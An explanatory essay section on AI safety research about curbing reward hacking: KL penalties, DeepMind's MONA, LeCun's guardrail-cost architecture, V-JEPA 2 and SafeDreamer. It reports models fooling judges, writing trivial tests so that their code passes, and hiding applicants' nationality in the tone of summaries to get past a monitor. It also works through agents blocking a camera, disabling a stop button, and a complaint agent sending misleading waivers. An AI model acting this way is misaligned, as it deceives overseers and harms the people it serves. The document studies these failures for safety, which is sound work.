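Ackermann and colleagues tested what happens without the penalty by training two small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came either from fixed rules or from another language model that acted as a judge and was given the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

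| Model size and source of reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, rules | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion, rules | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When rules set the reward, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy and hardly affected the larger one's. When a judge set the reward, removing the penalty ruined the larger model. Without the penalty, models learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The researchers proposed gradient regularisation instead, which steers training towards solutions where small changes to the network barely alter the reward, on the theory that sharp peaks in a reward are often errors. It did best in all four settings, although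 these models are tiny by current standards.

The penalty doesn't always stop a model from exploiting the judge used to train it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters learned to do so at every penalty strength tried, from 0.001 to 0.1. One explanation, from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that the penalty controls how far a model moves but not in which direction, so it holds back good changes as much as bad ones.

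On tasks with checkable answers, the penalty does not remove cheats that fool the checker. If an honest solution and a cheat both earn 1, the formula for the best penalised policy implies that their relative probability stays the same as in the base model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case in which training had made a model cheat less than its base model did. A stronger penalty cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

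The base model's behaviour therefore matters a great deal, and it can be easy to spoil. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned models on about 15,600 example solutions, of which only 1.2% contained reward hacking. That small share had a large influence on how the models behaved in later reinforcement learning. A KL penalty towards a model fine-tuned on such examples would help preserve any reward hacking that model had learned.

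## Short-horizon optimisation with far-sighted approval

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a method with a narrower target than a penalty for departing from a base policy. It aims to stop an agent from learning plans in which an early step earns little by itself but sets up a large undeserved reward later. They call this multi-step reward hacking and define it as a strategy with at least two steps that produce the high reward together but not separately.

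MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains an agent to increase only the immediate reward for each step, so a later payoff never reinforces the earlier actions that set it up. This alone would give the agent no reason to do useful groundwork, so an overseer adds approval for actions that seem useful for the rest of the task.

### The two training objectives

In state *s*<sub>t</sub>, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises the current reward plus the discounted rewards expected afterwards:

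$$\max_a\left(R(s_t,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^{k}R(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\right]\right)$$

MONA drops the later rewards, which is equivalent to setting γ to zero, and adds the overseer's approval, *A*:

$$\max_a\big(R(s_t,a)+A(s_t,a)\big)$$

The training program cuts each recorded run into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and applies a standard learning algorithm.

Suppose the complaint agent now works in two steps, first recording the complaint in the company's files and then replying to the customer. If it files the complaint as a "general enquiry", the regulator will find little evidence later, and the expected fine for a misleading waiver falls to 1. The waiver then earns 11 from any customer. An overseer who doesn't know about this effect reads each record and gives 2 points for an accurate one and 0 for a vague one. The next table shows the results for a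 vocal customer, without discounting.

| First step | Approval | Best reply afterwards | Net profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate record | 2 | Partial refund | 5 | 7 |
| "General enquiry" | 0 | Misleading waiver | 11 | 11 |

Ordinary training compares the totals, so the agent learns to misfile the complaint and send the waiver. MONA compares only the approvals in the first step, so the agent learns to keep accurate records. With the complaint properly documented, the partial refund then earns the most. Any gap in approval is enough to prevent misfiling under MONA, but under ordinary training the overseer would have to make the gap larger than 6, and so would need to know roughly how much the agent stands to gain later.

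Quiet customers do not get this protection. Even when the record is accurate, sending them the waiver earns 10 in a single step, so an agent trained with MONA learns to send it.

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the agent's incentives with causal graphs, much as Holtman does. At each step, an ordinary learner has an incentive to influence both current and later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only its current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent may therefore still try to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

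They also prove that short-sighted training doesn't have to produce a weak agent. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward that an expert would be expected to earn afterwards. The MONA agent then earns at least as much as the expert from every starting state, because at each step it picks the action that would earn the most if the expert took over next. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent. These results concern measured reward, so they don't show that the agent behaves as its designers want.

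### Process-based and outcome-based reward

Outcome-based reward scores the final result of a task, such as whether a program works, while process-based reward scores the individual steps. MONA is close to process-based reward. But in a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah separate the source of the reward from whether training credits a step with rewards that arrive later. They describe the latter as the paper's main focus.

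A developer can reward every step and still train the agent to maximise the sum of those rewards. The agent then learns steps that look good to the overseer and also lead to a high final score, so it can learn a well-disguised hack that does both. David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, told the podcaster Daniel Filan that some researchers once used "process supervision" for what is now called MONA, but that the term has come to mean rewarding steps without the short horizon. He also calls reinforcement learning from human feedback "kind of MONA already", because developers usually optimise one response at a time. The short horizon matters more for agents that take many steps before anyone scores the result.

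### Tests that the programmer writes

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve short Python problems. For each problem, it wrote ten tests and then code to pass them. A second copy of Gemini scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code earned reward for passing the model's own tests, minus a small penalty for length. Because Gemini could already solve such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

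After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. On a number-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged, while the MONA model's code sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher scores on the models' own tests but lower scores on high-quality tests the researchers had held back.

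Both methods used the same feedback, so the difference came from whether the reward for passing tests also reinforced how the model wrote them. Filan asked why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests too, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner thinks the scoring model probably favoured more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He considers this realistic because a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the experiment depends partly on an overseer that slightly prefers thorough tests.

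### Loan decisions and hidden nationality

The second experiment tested whether a model would get forbidden information past a monitor. Gemini read an invented loan application and wrote a summary, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. In the training data, the rewarded answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted the answer only 70% of the time. The monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

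A rewarded decision earned 1 and any other decision lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In five runs, MONA reached roughly this limit. The ordinarily trained model achieved a nearly perfect score, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not.

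The ordinary model had encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. For an applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the applicant was Welsh, but warned that little disposable income remained when the applicant was English.

The monitor may have had little to do with this secrecy. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone, probably because Gemini tended not to mention it even before training. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals between steps, but it is weaker evidence that pressure from a monitor causes them.

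A summary might also accidentally contain hints of nationality, and MONA rewards the second step for using them. Lindner told Filan that this might happen with stronger training or a model better at decoding. He expects it to be less likely when a hack requires more information than the single bit needed to distinguish two nationalities.

### Camera Dropbox

The third experiment used a 4×4 grid, which allowed longer plans than the researchers could study with language models. The agent can push two boxes around the grid. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole, and the run ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can then push in both.

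The researchers based approval on a separate policy trained to push in exactly one box, calculating how much reward that policy could expect after each action. They then varied the training horizon from one step, which is MONA, to the full 50 steps. The one-step agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon lengthened, agents began to block the camera, first from positions where this strategy took the fewest steps.

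When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. This narrowed the range of horizons that gave good behaviour without hacking, but a usable range remained. Lindner said he had expected the errors to do more damage. But random errors are a mild test, because a real overseer's mistakes may consistently favour the same kinds of action.

In another run, the agent started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behaviour. This suggests that the method can remove existing hacks as well as keep an agent from discovering them.

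A longer horizon doesn't always earn an agent more reward. Lindner's example is roughly a choice between two paths, one with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other with −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the first path again. Because short-sighted agents can unintentionally follow either good or bad long plans, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a short horizon rules out a given class of hacks.

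The researchers built one more environment, in which ordinary training did not behave as they expected. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could pay more than the other in half of them. They could have colluded by taking turns to win for a penny. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of signalling to each other but then settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame their training set-up for the lack of collusion. An incentive for a multi-step hack therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

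### Heath's reproduction

In the March 2026 preprint *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath re-examined the grid experiment and tried replacing its exact approval with a learned estimate. Heath is an independent researcher who had no part in the original paper.

| Training method | Origin of the figures | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Data released with the original paper | 91.5% | 7.7% |
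| MONA, exact approval | Data released with the original paper | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | Heath's own training | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from the released data and did not retrain those agents, so the figures confirm what the original team recorded but aren't an independent replication. He did rerun the simpler version of the experiment, which calculates the best action in every position without a neural network.

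For the learned approval, Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled situations and actions. One estimated the chance of the intended behaviour and the other the chance of hacking, and he used the difference between the two estimates as the approval. His best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The other runs in this series used between 768 and 3,072 steps, and most settings had only one run.

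Heath points out that an agent that rarely completes the task has few opportunities to hack it. The 0% in the last row may therefore reflect poor training rather than good oversight, and with a longer run the agent could learn to complete the task or to hack it. The classifiers also had to learn what hacking looks like, but Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for overseers who can't recognise a hack and so couldn't supply reliable examples.

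### Ways of deciding what to approve

The overseer has to base approval on how promising an action looks, without using its observed results. They can ask the agent for an explanation, consult another AI system or spend thousands of hours on research. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer judges an action | Main drawback |
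|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Excludes plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Excludes plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee the payoff from a hack without reporting that it is a hack |
| Finishes the task itself, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
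| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and scores the result | Prevents only hacks that depend on something missing from the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and scores the result | Equivalent to ordinary training |

The main experiments with language models used the second method. The researchers also tried something close to the fourth on the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used the score for that decision as approval. The frozen copy could not learn a code with the agent, but it still reacted to positive or negative tone as the original model did, so the agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone. MONA's short horizon didn't prevent this, because the approval already included the later result.

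The same problem can arise when an overseer imagines a plan's outcome and misjudges it. Filan raised this objection, citing a 2020 essay in which the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that approval can then reward bad long-term plans. In the complaint example, the overseer might notice that complaints filed as general enquiries tend to end profitably. If she approves of such records without asking why, the profit from the waiver counts in the first step after all.

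Filan concluded that the dangerous overseer is one who foresees the payoff but not the misconduct behind it. An overseer who foresees neither gives the set-up no extra approval, and one who foresees both rejects it. Lindner agreed, but expects this combination to be uncommon outside cases like prediction markets. Filan was less sure. He suggested that an agent might delegate its work to a company or a computer program, and the overseer might correctly expect good figures from it without being able to trace how it would produce them. The experiments don't show how often this would happen with real overseers.

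### Hacks that fit into one step

In the programming experiment, models sometimes wrote code that listed the right answer to each test. MONA doesn't discourage this, because it takes only one step. The penalty for long code cancelled out any reward the models gained this way. Flattery is another single-step hack, since a chatbot can earn a better rating by agreeing with its user in one reply.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to detect, because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead its overseer, and that they usually do less damage. Both claims depend on the size of the step. Lindner suggests, for example, that an overseer might assess an agent's approach after an hour of research instead of scoring the final result after a day. He would use the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't reverse.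 For a very capable agent, that step could be short, leaving the overseer with many more steps to judge.

MONA also doesn't control goals that come from sources other than the rewards. A model might acquire a long-term aim in earlier training and use one step to commit itself to later steps. The short horizon means only that reinforcement learning gives it no incentive to do so.

### Good plans that the overseer can't foresee

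An agent trained with MONA has no incentive to learn a good plan whose first steps look pointless. Farquhar and colleagues think, for example, that MONA would have made it difficult or impossible for the Go program AlphaGo to learn move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled expert observers but turned out to be excellent.

Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts the example is so clear. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so strong players might have given it some approval. Filan proposed training a Go program using a good amateur's judgements as the approval signal, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expects such agents to exceed their overseers because judging a proposal is easier than inventing one. He often recognises that a student's research plan is excellent even though he wouldn't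 have thought of it himself.

It is hard to tell from the existing experiments how much performance MONA loses, because the researchers chose tasks in which the measured reward was wrong. MONA scored lower on that reward but did better at what the researchers wanted. If the reward were accurate, the short horizon could not raise the best achievable performance and might lower it. Good approval is also expensive to collect, and Lindner thinks the expense probably outweighs any computing power saved by ignoring later rewards.

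### When developers might use it

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, and wrote in the comments on the blog post that there was little serious reward hacking at the time. That assessment soon became outdated, since GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often in METR's tests in 2026. But such cheating may take only a single step, in which case MONA would not remove the incentive for it.

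They make an exception when developers can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Suppose an agent told to make money starts sending malicious software, and a scanner penalises the agent. Ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent gains nothing from compressing it unless the overseer sees a reason to approve.

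The language-model experiments had only two steps, and the researchers designed them to make hacking easy to observe. They had tried more realistic tasks, but at the time they found it very hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. Lindner expected this to be much easier by mid-2025, although the core team had moved on to other projects. Heath's study a year later still used the 4×4 grid. Lindner most wants to see a test that starts with a serious attempt to build the best possible agent for a real task, then compares different kinds of approval on it.

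## LeCun's objective-driven architecture with built-in guardrail costs

MONA needs an overseer to judge each step of a task. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) instead describes an agent that judges its own plans, partly with a cost function that engineers write and training can't change. This position paper is mainly about how machines might learn as efficiently as animals do and mentions safety guardrails only in passing. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) gave them a much larger role.

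LeCun uses "cost" for everything the agent tries to minimise, including failure at its task. In earlier sections, the word referred only to harm.

### The modules

The architecture has six modules, one of which, the cost module, has two parts.

| Module | What it does | Fixed or trained |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from sensor data | Trained |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what would follow from an action | Trained |
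| Cost: intrinsic cost | Gives each state a number for its immediate "discomfort" | Fixed |
| Cost: critic | Predicts future intrinsic cost | Trained |
| Actor | Searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost | A search procedure, plus trained shortcuts |
| Short-term memory | Stores states together with their intrinsic costs | Filled during use |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to the current task | LeCun leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals |

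Engineers define the agent's basic drives in the intrinsic cost. For a robot, LeCun suggests equivalents of pain and hunger, such as a high cost for overloaded joints or a low battery. He also suggests curiosity, a liking for people's company and praise, and discomfort at their pain. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, Meta AI's summary of the proposal, also lists violating hard-coded behavioural constraints as a source of cost. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside interference can make the agent drift towards bad behaviour.

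The critic saves the agent from having to simulate the distant future. During training, it takes a past state *s*<sub>τ</sub> from memory, along with the intrinsic cost recorded δ steps later, and adjusts itself to reduce the squared error

$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta})-TC(s_\tau)\rVert^2$$

*IC* is the intrinsic cost and *TC* the critic's estimate (the "trainable cost"). Each is a weighted sum of several terms, so the cost of a state is

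$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

The configurator sets the weights *u* and *v*, which lets the agent concentrate on different subgoals at different times.

### Planning as a search for the lowest cost

When the agent has time to think, it goes through these steps:

1. The perception module estimates the current state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
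4. The cost module adds up the costs of those states.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and the agent repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has a low-cost plan.
6. The agent performs the first action, or the first few, and starts again from the new state.

Engineers call this model-predictive control and have long used it with models written by hand. In LeCun's version, the agent learns its world model. He also wants every module to be differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to any planned action would alter the total cost, then adjust all the actions at once to lower it. If the choices are discrete, like moves in a board game, the agent can use a tree search instead.

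In the 2024 lecture, LeCun divides the total into a task cost and guardrail costs. With *ŝ*<sub>t</sub> for the predicted state after *t* steps and *G* for the sum of the guardrail costs, the agent minimises

$$F(a_0,\dots,a_{T-1})=C_{\text{task}}(\hat s_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}G(\hat s_t)$$

The task cost depends on how far the final state is from the goal. The guardrail costs apply to every state along the way, so a kitchen robot's plan that puts a knife in the right drawer still incurs a cost if the knife passes close to someone's hand.

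Minimising *F* is the same as maximising −*F*, so this agent is a reward maximiser whose reward is −*F*. LeCun recommends abandoning reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control, and would use reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan's outcome differs from the agent's prediction. That changes how the agent learns, but it still picks the actions with the lowest predicted *F*. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes, likewise describes the architecture's overall aim as minimising expected future cost.

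### The claim of safety by construction

LeCun said in the lecture that guardrail objectives can make such systems "safe by construction", and that people will make them subservient by designing their goals and guardrails. He contrasted them with language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer incorrect, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one, but models that check and revise their work often do.

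LeCun's argument for the design doesn't depend on that formula. A planner chooses whatever minimises its objectives, so a user can't persuade it to ignore a guardrail, as one might persuade a chatbot to ignore its training. If the search works and the predictions are right, the agent will choose a plan that breaks a guardrail only when every alternative has a higher total cost. This is an advantage over relying on a network's trained habits, which may not carry over to new situations.

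The argument applies only when the agent plans. LeCun's agent also has a fast mode, in which a trained policy turns the perceived state into an action without using the world model or the cost module. The agent trains this policy to imitate the results of earlier planning, so the guardrail affects fast-mode actions only through training. Designers could reserve the fast mode for harmless actions, but the agent would then need a reliable way to tell which actions are harmless.

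The weights are another weak point, because an immutable guardrail function gives no protection if the configurator can set its weight to zero. LeCun recognises a version of this problem and suggests that the configurator should only adjust simple weights on the intrinsic cost, since anything more complex could make the agent's drives, including its guardrails, hard to control. A designer could go further and fix the guardrail weights permanently.

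### When the world model is wrong about the customer

Suppose the company builds its complaint agent this way. The task cost is minus the net profit, and the guardrail adds 100 whenever the predicted harm to the customer exceeds 3, which is large enough to work like a ban. The next table shows the agent's calculation for a quiet customer, first with an accurate world model and then with one that makes a single mistake.

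| Action | Task cost | Predicted harm, accurate model | Total cost | Predicted harm, mistaken model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Partial refund | −5 | 1 | −5 | 1 | −5 |
| Stalling | −8 | 6 | 92 | 6 | 92 |
| Misleading waiver | −10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | −10 |

With the accurate model, the agent gives a partial refund. The mistaken model predicts that a customer who signs the waiver has understood it and is content. The waiver then has the lowest cost, so the agent sends it, and the customer suffers a harm of 9. The guardrail applied its rule correctly, but the predicted state was wrong. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the agent doesn't expect the waiver to incur it.

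A world model could easily learn this mistake. Quiet customers who sign a waiver and customers who are happy with their refund both rarely write again, so the company's records of the two groups may look similar.

The planner also makes errors like this more likely to matter. Suppose it can draft many waivers that each earn 10 and do 9 in harm. The world model's harm estimates are right on average, with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A waiver gets under the guardrail's limit of 3 only if the model underestimates its harm by at least 6, which happens about once in 740 drafts. If the planner considers 1,000 drafts, there is a 74% chance that at least one gets through, and the planner will choose it. Reducing the standard deviation to 1.5 cuts that chance to 3%, but considering 100,000 drafts at that accuracy raises it to 96%. A planner that searches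 more plans therefore needs more accurate predictions, for the strange plans it finds as well as for ordinary ones.

LeCun's 2024 list of problems to solve includes planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space. He describes a partial remedy in which the world model predicts several plausible outcomes for each plan, so the agent can plan for the average outcome or the worst one.

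In the complaint example, a better model might give the waiver a 1% chance of misleading the customer, which is still far too low but enough for the two planning methods to lead to different choices. An agent that plans for the average adds 1% of the penalty to the waiver's task cost, for a total of −9, and sends the waiver. It would switch to the partial refund only if the predicted chance were above 5%. An agent that plans for the worst case counts the full penalty and gives the partial refund. Worst-case planning tolerates badly wrong probabilities, as long as the model includes the harmful outcome in its predictions. It also makes the agent overly cautious, as a strict shield does.

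Designers could instead penalise plans that lead to unfamiliar situations, where predictions are least reliable. Like keeping the agent close to a base policy, this would make it harder for the agent to discover new solutions. It would also keep the agent from collecting the experience it needs to correct its world model.

### What the predicted state leaves out

A guardrail cost can use only the information in the predicted state. LeCun favours a type of world model called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out unpredictable detail. A self-driving car's summary can safely omit the movement of individual leaves. But the complaint agent's summary might also omit whether a customer sounds confused, and a guardrail against misleading people would then lack the information it needs.

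Long-term planning makes the summaries even more abstract. In LeCun's example of a trip from a New York office to Paris, the highest-level plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane, and lower levels work out how to leave the building and find a taxi. He puts guardrails at every level. But suppose a company's agent makes a yearly plan to cut refund spending by a tenth. The predicted state at that level may not include individual customers, so the plan passes the guardrail there. The lower levels then receive a target they can meet most easily by stalling customers, and only their own guardrails can prevent this.

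LeCun's group was also working on dialogue systems that plan an answer in abstract form and then use a language model to put it into words. A guardrail on the plan doesn't check that wording. The complaint agent could plan an honest explanation of a settlement, and the language model could still phrase it in a way that misleads the customer, so the company would need a second check on the finished text.

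A fixed guardrail can also end up measuring the wrong thing when other modules learn. Suppose one number in the predicted state represents a customer's distress, and the guardrail adds a cost when that number is high. If the perception module keeps learning, the same number may come to represent something else, but the guardrail will still penalise high values. Designers can prevent this by freezing the perception module too, but then the agent can't learn to notice anything new.

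### Writing a fixed cost for kindness and control

Some guardrails are easy to write. For example, a robot can measure the force in its arm, and engineers can attach a high cost to exceeding a limit. But nobody yet knows how to write a fixed cost that would make a capable agent kind, or willing to let people correct it.

An agent could satisfy the social drives LeCun suggests without helping people. If it likes praise, it can earn it by helping people, but also by flattering them, pressuring them or asking for thanks before they realise what they have agreed to. If people's pain causes it discomfort, it can reduce that discomfort by relieving the pain or by avoiding finding out about it. LeCun suggests these drives only briefly, in a paper on another subject, and a more careful version might close some of the gaps.

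Engineers could instead train a network on people's judgements of which outcomes are good, then freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost. This would be more flexible than a handwritten formula. However, the planner could exploit the network's errors, as with the learned cost models for language models, and the frozen network couldn't learn from those errors.

Other drives in the proposal give the agent reasons to resist control. If the cost function penalises a low battery, the agent has a reason to protect its power supply, including from operators who want to switch it off. A curious agent has a reason to resist being confined to familiar work. Leaving out these drives would not solve the problem, because an ordinary task can also give an agent a reason to avoid being stopped. The world model also needs varied experience, which is why LeCun includes curiosity.

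In response to fears of an AI takeover, LeCun argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, even in humans. But an agent can resist control without that desire. In Holtman's paperclip factory, disabling the stop button gained the agent 60 extra paperclips. If each paperclip lowers the task cost by 1, the guardrail cost for disabling the button must be more than 60 to deter the agent. For a run of 100 steps instead of ten, it must be more than 960. A guardrail strong enough for a short job may therefore be too weak for a long one, unless the designers cap the task cost or forbid the action outright.

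### A learned critic alongside a fixed cost

Even a perfect intrinsic cost would not fully determine the agent's behaviour, because the agent relies on the critic to estimate costs beyond its planning horizon. The critic learns from the costs stored in memory, which depend on what the agent perceived.

Suppose the company's agent plans only as far as the customer's signature and leaves later consequences to the critic. Its memory holds 100 cases in which customers signed misleading waivers. All of them lost money, but only two wrote back in distress. The intrinsic cost module recorded a cost of 100 for each of those two cases and 0 for the other 98, because the agent perceived nothing wrong in them. A critic that minimises squared error predicts the average, 2. The waiver's total cost is then −10 + 2 = −8, lower than the −5 for a partial refund, so the agent sends the waiver. The engineers'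 rule about distress hasn't changed, but the agent has learned that waivers seldom lead to distress it will notice.

The critic's estimates of future cost can also be wrong for plans unlike anything in its memory. A planner that searches widely will favour unusual plans whose future costs the critic underestimates, just as it favours plans whose effects the world model mispredicts.

### Repairs and defences

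One proposed fix is a monitor that records how much each cost term contributes to the agent's plans. If saving energy or making money contributed far more than usual to a plan, and people's welfare far less, the monitor would make the agent plan again at a higher level. This might catch a sudden change in the agent's priorities. It would not catch the waiver, because the mistaken world model predicts little harm and the plan appears to provide good service at a profit.

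A stronger defence is that the modules are separate, so after a bad decision an engineer could look up which predicted state gave the plan a low cost. In the complaint example, the log would contain a predicted harm of 1 for every waiver. If a clerk phoned ten of those customers, the company would find that its world model was wrong and could collect better data. A single large network trained on profit may contain no such prediction to check. The advantage depends on people being able to interpret the predicted states, which in a trained network are long lists of numbers.

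LeCun expects engineers to solve alignment through trial and error and sandbox testing, as they make other technology reliable. He compares designing objectives for AI to making laws, which already govern entities more capable than any one person, such as companies. But lawmakers regularly close loopholes after somebody has used them, whereas LeCun rules out changing the intrinsic cost, either externally or through learning, in the 2022 paper. Engineers could revise the cost during development and freeze it on release, but the owners of a released agent would then have no equivalent of Holtman's input terminal for replacing a bad reward function. If they kept such a terminal, they would need to protect it from attackers and from the agent.

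LeCun also wants AI platforms to be open source and to share their guardrails, but anyone who can edit a copy could remove its guardrails. His answer to misuse is that AI systems run by well-meaning people would stop the harmful ones. This is a claim about the balance of power between AI systems, not about how well guardrails work.

### Planning on robot arms

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports a test of LeCun's preferred kind of world model on real robots. Researchers first trained a network to predict missing parts of videos. They then froze it and trained a second network, with about 300 million parameters, to predict how the scene would change when a robot arm moved. They trained the second network on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, without rewards or success labels. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

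The robot receives a picture of the goal. If *z*<sub>g</sub> is the network's summary of that picture, and *P* is the predicted summary after a sequence of actions from the present state, the planner minimises

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T})=\lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};s_k,z_k)-z_g\rVert_1$$

This is a task cost with no guardrail term, so the planner would treat a path through a glass of water like any other path that led to the same predicted ending. The researchers did restrict each movement to about 13 centimetres, because the training data contained few larger ones and the model's predictions for them were less reliable. That limit acts as a simple filter on actions, though the researchers added it for accuracy rather than safety.

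To find a plan, the program draws hundreds of random action sequences, keeps the ones with the lowest predicted cost, and draws new sequences that resemble them. After several rounds, the robot performs the first action and plans again. The researchers tested this method on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations.

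| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a held cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move a held box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

These results support the claim that an agent can plan with a model learned mostly from watching. They don't test guardrails, but they do show how prediction errors affect a plan. In one reaching task, the planner's cost was lowest for a movement about half as long as the correct one. The robot could make up the distance on later steps because it planned again after every movement, but replanning couldn't have corrected a mistake that broke something.

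The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model had to infer the direction of each movement from the picture. Prediction errors also accumulated over longer plans, and the pick-and-place tasks needed pictures of two intermediate goals. A guardrail that depended on the same predictions would share these weaknesses.

### A learned world model with a cost limit

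In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing a guardrail. They cite LeCun's architecture as a forerunner but build on DreamerV3, a different agent with a learned world model. Their world model predicts rewards and safety costs as well as observations.

One version of SafeDreamer plans before each action. It simulates about 500 sequences of 15 steps and estimates the reward and safety cost of each. If enough sequences stay under the cost limit, it discards the rest and favours those with the highest reward. Otherwise it favours those with the lowest cost. It repeats this six times, drawing new sequences that resemble the best ones, and then acts. Because it applies the limit before comparing rewards, a high reward can't outweigh the limit as it could outweigh a guardrail cost added to the total. Another version doesn't plan when it acts. It uses a policy trained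 on futures simulated by the world model, with a Lagrange multiplier to control safety cost.

On five tasks in which simulated robots had to steer around obstacles using camera images, the second version earned about as much reward as earlier methods such as LAMBDA and reduced costs by 94.3%, the paper's headline figure. Like LeCun's fast mode, this version uses its world model during training but not when it acts. Huang and colleagues also compared it with DreamerV3, which has no safety component, on two racing tasks.

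| Task | Reward, DreamerV3 | Reward, SafeDreamer | Cost, DreamerV3 | Cost, SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing (cost for skidding) | 775.1 | 763.1 | 580.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne (avoiding barriers and fences) | 32.2 | 25.3 | 56.36 | 0.43 |

Safety reduced the reward by less than 2% in the first task and by 21% in the second. In a driving simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten tests on the same road it had trained on. It still had an average cost of 2.2 per trip, with 1 point for each step in which it collided or left the road.

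The planning version did better than the trained policy where obstacles moved, perhaps because it could predict their movements as it went. But it had trouble discovering the efficient technique of wedging itself against a box to push it. Huang and colleagues also gave an ordinary planner the simulator in place of a learned world model, so its predictions were exact. It still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles, because it looked only 15 steps ahead and had no critic to estimate later costs. Designers therefore can't solve the problem of critic errors just by removing the critic.

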